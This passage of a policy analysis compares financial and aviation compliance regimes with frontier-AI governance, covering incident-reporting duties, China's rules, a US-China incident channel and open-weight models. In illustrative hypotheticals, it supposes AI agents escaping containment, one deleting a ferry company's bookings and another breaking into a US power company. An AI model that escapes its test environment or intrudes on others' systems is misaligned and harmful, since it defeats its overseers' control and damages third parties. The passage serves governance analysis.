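The grey list carries no formal sanction. The FATF asks all countries to apply stricter checks, and in the worst cases countermeasures, only against countries on its "black list". Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on that list in October 2022. But banks also respond to the grey list. They may ask more questions about a payment from a listed country, charge more for it, or decline the business.

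### Does grey-listing reduce capital flows?

Kida and Paetzold's 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, covers 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries differ from others in many ways, so in a simple comparison the effects of a war or a debt crisis could look like effects of listing. To estimate the effect of listing, Kida and Paetzold used a machine learning method to select which of many possible factors to control for.

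They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For an economy of $400 billion, that would be about $30 billion. Foreign direct investment fell by 3% of GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds fell by 2.9% of GDP.

These effects are very large, and the method can't rule out that something unmeasured caused both the listing and the fall. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect using data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer cross-border payments, while the number they sent didn't change. The studies don't directly contradict each other, since one measures the value of capital and the other counts payments, but the size of the penalty remains quite uncertain.

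There is better evidence that governments react. In a 2019 article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime.

### Good laws, weak practice

Countries have been better at passing anti-money-laundering laws than at using them effectively. In its 2022 review, the FATF reported that countries had adequately written 76% of its recommendations into their rules, up from 36% in 2012. On company ownership, 52% of the countries assessed had the necessary laws, but only 9% were using them effectively.

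For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested the ownership rules by posing as customers and sending more than 7,400 emails to company-formation firms in 182 countries. Under international standards, such firms should ask for proof of identity. Of the firms that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no documents.

Firms were no more careful when the email mentioned the international rules, and less careful when it offered extra money to ignore them. Firms in tax havens, which had been under international pressure for years, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. This suggests that pressure can change practice, but also that the countries applying it may escape it themselves.

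As with a money laundering law, anyone can check that an AI developer's published safety framework exists. Finding out whether staff follow it would require unannounced tests like the ones these researchers ran.

### Four conditions, and how AI compares

Both regimes have changed what governments do, though less than their ratings imply. They had four advantages that an AI regime would need to obtain or find substitutes for.

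| Condition | Aviation | Money laundering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many willing participants | Nearly every country belongs to ICAO | More than 200 countries and territories have made the commitment | Ten governments in the testing network; mostly voluntary promises elsewhere |
| Observable conduct | Flights, licences and maintenance records | Laws are easy to see, banks' daily practice much less so | Released models are visible; training and internal use mostly aren't |
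| A valuable market | Routes to the United States | Foreign capital and payments | Large markets, but ones that may depend on the excluded model |
| A route back | Repair plan, expert help, new assessment | Agreed plan, followed by a visit | No general procedure; Anthropic negotiated its own return in June 2026 |

The last row is probably the easiest to copy. An AI authority could publish what a developer must fix, offer technical help and set a date for a new test. It could also suspend only the developer's new models, much as the FAA leaves existing flights alone. That would make the threat of suspension more believable, but it would not help if the danger lay in a model already on sale.

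The size of the market gives Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries some chance of working. But the weaknesses Mehta identifies in the comparison with finance apply here too. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but no accounting rule ties a model's capabilities to anything an inspector can add up. Investors also reprice a bank's risk continuously, while nothing similar happens to an AI developer. This second difference matters especially for the FATF's method, because the grey list works only if banks and investors act on it.

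Time is a greater obstacle. Mehta puts AI's cycles at weeks to quarters. In Gan's example, a country that trails the leader catches up in 12 months, less than half the time Mexico spent in Category 2. A penalty that accumulates at $40 million a month can wear down a government that wants more flights, but a developer that expects a decisive advantage within a year may accept the loss. If its model then causes a disaster, restoring its rating later won't help anyone. Mehta adds that AI has no equivalent of the central banks that can rescue the financial system after a failure.

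Regulators can also learn from aviation accidents. Crashes are rare but hard to hide, and investigators recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, so ICAO can correct a standard that doesn't work. Nobody yet knows which AI tests predict serious harm. Even if an audit confirmed that every country ran the agreed tests, other countries might still know little about whether the models were safe.

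The hardest case is a powerful country that breaks the rules. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on its recommendation about company ownership, but did not put it on the grey list. The FAA's ratings put pressure on countries whose airlines want to fly to the United States, but the FAA doesn't rate the United States. If an American rating system for AI made the same exception, it would leave out most of the leading developers.

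Other countries can sometimes act alone. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China and then the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which had approved it, did so. The two crashes had killed 346 people, so the reason for grounding it was strong and obvious to everyone. China and the EU could also use other planes while they waited.

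## Who remains outside: China, open-weight models and countries without duties

Most of the AI rules described so far come from the United States or the European Union. Most other governments don't require AI developers to report incidents or have their models tested. China has several strong developers but doesn't belong to the network of ten governments that test models together. Some developers also publish their models' weights, and after that nobody can withdraw access.

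### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

In August 2026 Schwab and colleagues published a survey of twenty jurisdictions without their own frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Five researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and recorded every provision on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing a search and finding nothing, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. A language model helped find most of the passages, and a researcher then compared them with the original text.

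Of the 382 provisions the study found, 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none. Non-binding guidance can still have force. A Japanese expert interviewed for the study said that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks its licence. But this pressure works on companies that a government already supervises or buys from, and the model's developer is often not one of them.

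The survey found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of incident report. Another 78 database entries confirm that a provision is absent, and one jurisdiction can have several such entries. Eight jurisdictions have no reporting duty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have only the duties that come from EU law.

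Schwab and colleagues consider a reporting duty enforceable only if it specifies who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to those who don't file it. Only three of the 27 provisions include both a deadline and a consequence for not filing. Two are in the EU's AI Act, and the third gives Brazilian courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI. South Korea has a binding AI law with its own computing threshold, but its only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

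Evaluation is similar, with only six of 136 provisions binding. Two of the six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract says there is no such duty outside the EU, which contradicts the paper's own findings.) Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

### Why the counts differ

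*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives a much shorter list. As of May 2026, it counts only the EU and California as requiring AI incident reports, with New York to follow in 2027. A third count, in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), assesses 24 countries.

| | Countries or jurisdictions | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
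| Schwab and colleagues | 20, without the US and China | Duties and recommendations, including those for banks, courts and online platforms | 27 provisions in ten jurisdictions |
| *A pragmatic classification framework* | Worldwide | Mandatory reporting specific to AI | The EU and California; New York from 2027 |
| World Internet Conference | 24, with the US and China | Official channels, legal duties and evidence that officials handle incidents | About a quarter have "relatively stable arrangements" |

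The first two sources agree that, outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions has a binding duty in force that makes model developers report serious incidents, which is the point that matters most for deviation. The shorter list omits Brazil's binding, AI-specific rule for its courts. *A pragmatic classification framework* also goes too far in saying that no other jurisdiction even encourages voluntary reports, because Singapore has recommended them since 2024.

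The third count needs more care because of who produced it. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese government event. Its staff wrote the report with researchers from three Chinese institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in how China's rules are portrayed. But one of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at the University of Cambridge, and the British Standards Institution also contributed.

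The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public information up to 31 August 2026, such as whether the law requires incident reports and whether these cover near misses. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators, and published no overall ranking. Only rules that mention AI count, so China gets no credit for its general cybersecurity law. The criteria mostly reward a country for having a rule, an institution or a record of action, rather than for the quality of its tests. EU law also counts separately for France, Germany and Italy, which may explain part of the quarter.

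The missing duties matter less when a failure affects many countries. In the earlier example, five damaged companies each had a 10% chance of revealing Developer B's role, so the chance that at least one would reveal it was 41%. Suppose the companies are in five different countries, and a duty to report raises a company's chance of revealing B's role to 50%. The overall chance rises to 67% if one country has a duty, 82% if two do, and 97% if all five do. The first few countries to adopt a duty therefore make the most difference. But if the agent damages only one company, in Chile, the chance stays at 10% whatever other countries require.

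### What China requires

China is not among the few places with a reporting duty specific to AI, but since 1 November 2025 it has had a broad duty to report cybersecurity incidents. According to China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, the duty applies to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one. This includes foreign companies. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on the nation, society or the economy. Causes include attacks and software defects.

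China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than those in Europe or the United States. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and other operators have four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025). The other operators report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provincial office then has an hour to pass major incidents on to the national office.

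Lawyers disagree about how serious an incident must be to require reporting. Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* concludes that even minor incidents are reportable. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) says the duty starts with "relatively large" incidents, such as one that affects the personal information of more than a million people. The translation refers to "any cybersecurity incidents", which favours the broader reading, but companies can't be sure the regulator will apply it that way.

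These rules cover some AI incidents that California's law does not. If an intruder copied the weights of an unreleased model, a Chinese developer would probably have four hours to report the theft, while California requires no report until someone is hurt. If an escaped agent deleted a Chinese ferry company's bookings, the ferry company might have to report it. It is less clear whether the agent's developer would have to, because the damage was to someone else's network. If a chatbot encouraged suicide, nobody would have to report it under these rules, because no network would be damaged.

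China regulates some uses of AI directly. The World Internet Conference lists rules on generative AI services, chatbots that imitate people and labels for AI-generated content, as well as official guidance on agents from May 2026. An industry alliance has organised a voluntary safety commitment for Chinese companies. In July 2026 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. The Beijing institute that helped to write the comparison of 24 countries runs a public safety benchmark. But the international network's joint exercises haven't included Chinese institutes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that scores well in Beijing would also score well in London.

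China is also building international institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair AI. The chair's statement from a conference held there at the same time called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis management. These efforts could bring in countries that the Western arrangements have left out. They could also create two clubs with different rules, and a developer excluded from one would then lose only part of its market.

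### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

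The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue with China would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November talks had not yet taken place. The two countries had agreed to create an AI incident channel, but public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), and there was no public sign that it was working.

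A working channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into an American power company, American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state. If Beijing immediately told them when the agent had escaped and which servers it was using, they could check the story against the power company's records. A warning that came only after the Americans complained would be much less convincing.

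The channel would do little to expose cheating, because each government would decide what to disclose and neither would report its own secret programme. In Gan's example, cheating on a pause stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, and voluntary alerts would hardly raise that chance. The two governments also plan to exchange practices for evaluating and testing models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). This exchange may be more useful, because each government would have to understand the other's tests before it could rely on the results.

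### Weights that anyone can download

Access conditions work only if someone can switch off access. Anthropic could do this with Fable 5 in June because it controlled where the model ran. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't check who they are, stop them from removing the safeguards or take the model back. A court can order a website to delete the weights, but this won't remove the copies people have already made.

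A government can still forbid its hospitals to use an open-weight model, or its cloud companies to offer one, but these bans mainly affect people who obey the law. The American framework for giving the government early access to models reportedly excludes open-weight ones.

Open-weight models are easier to test because institutes don't need the developer's permission, so a dangerous ability is likely to be discovered. In the two-developer game, however, certain detection isn't enough to make a developer comply. If p is 1 but the developer earns so little abroad from a free model that L is only 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.5. That is too low to make complying the better choice, and only a third of what a closed developer faces when p is 0.5 and L is 3. The comparison may be a little unfair to the open developer, which might also gain less from deviating because it gives its model away.

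Open models also weaken the conditions on closed ones, because a user who loses vetted access can download a substitute. Vetted access delays misuse by roughly the time it takes open models to catch up. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it to fix the flaws found with the closed model.

### Moonshot's restraint

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

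Removing the material from training makes particular sense for an open model. People who download the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it what it never learned is harder, because they would need the missing material and enough computing power to train on it. A determined government could do this, but many criminals probably couldn't.

No international agreement required Moonshot to do this, so a developer can show restraint without one. But Moonshot gave up only a small part of the model's improvement. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. The model can still do most of the test tasks, though the share it fails doubled from 9.5% to 19%. We can't infer from this whether Moonshot would have accepted a score of 40% while a competitor was preparing to release a model that scored 90%.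 An agreement would be needed most for sacrifices of that size.

Competitors can confirm the 81% by testing the weights, though they can't verify most safety promises. But they can't find out whether Moonshot has kept a stronger version for its own use or for the Chinese government. An American developer deciding how careful to be might worry more about that version than the public one.

The model's weights were published twelve days after its release. A shared rule could use such an interval for outside testing, while the model still runs only on the developer's computers. The weights would then be published if the testers found no severe danger. The World Internet Conference also suggests phased releases that depend on a model's capabilities and the risk of misuse. Twelve days is short for a serious test, but an access condition can only work before the weights are published.

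### Binding agreement or common practice first?

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, doubts that binding coordination is possible at present. According to a summary by Schwab and colleagues, it gives three reasons: private companies hold the data on what their models can do, rivalry between the great powers rules out binding commitments, and international institutions can't enforce anything. Chatham House expects this to change only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

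Anton Leicht is sceptical for a related reason. He argues that international agreements can't bind an American government that sees control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without a frontier developer should regulate how people use AI, since they have little influence over how companies build it. Most of the rules Schwab and colleagues found in the twenty jurisdictions already regulate use.

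The events of 2026 mostly support the sceptics' argument about rivalry, since the September summit produced a dialogue and a planned channel but no binding limits. Their argument about private data is weaker where a government has a large market. The EU can demand documents and access to a model, and OpenAI sent it an incident report that California never required. Most of the twenty jurisdictions couldn't make such demands on their own.

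The alternative is to develop common practices first and make them binding later. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes (2026), who accepts that the obstacles are structural but expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments lead to shared assessments and standards, and eventually to market expectations that work much like regulation. Some common ground exists. The World Internet Conference report, written mainly by Chinese researchers, recommends sharing near misses and using common reporting fields that draw on the OECD's framework. For evaluations, it recommends starting by exchanging methods and running joint tests, and only then exploring mutual recognition. The network of ten governments has started in much the same way.

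If Chatham House is right that governments will act only after a crisis, that is a good reason to start early, because they would then be in a hurry and use whatever was available. If American and Chinese officials already had the same incident form and had compared their tests, they could make these binding within weeks. Otherwise they would first have to agree on what an incident is. Delay also costs companies money. Christoph warns that when official guidance is vague, companies build a separate compliance system for each market, and these systems are expensive to unify later.

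Common practices carry no penalties, so they help most when developers would follow a rule if they trusted each other to do the same. A country with little power over other developers could rely on a more powerful partner to deter them. Iradukunda suggests that such a country keep its own database of serious incidents, using the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the EU's AI Office, which could then use its powers against the developer involved. Iradukunda also warns that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements, and that the AI Office has too few resources.

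Governments can also set testing requirements when they buy AI. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to provide test evidence and to have the system rechecked after a major model update. Several countries could ask for the same evidence without signing a treaty. This would work even for a model that anyone can download, because a ministry usually pays a company to install and maintain it, and that company would have to provide the test results.
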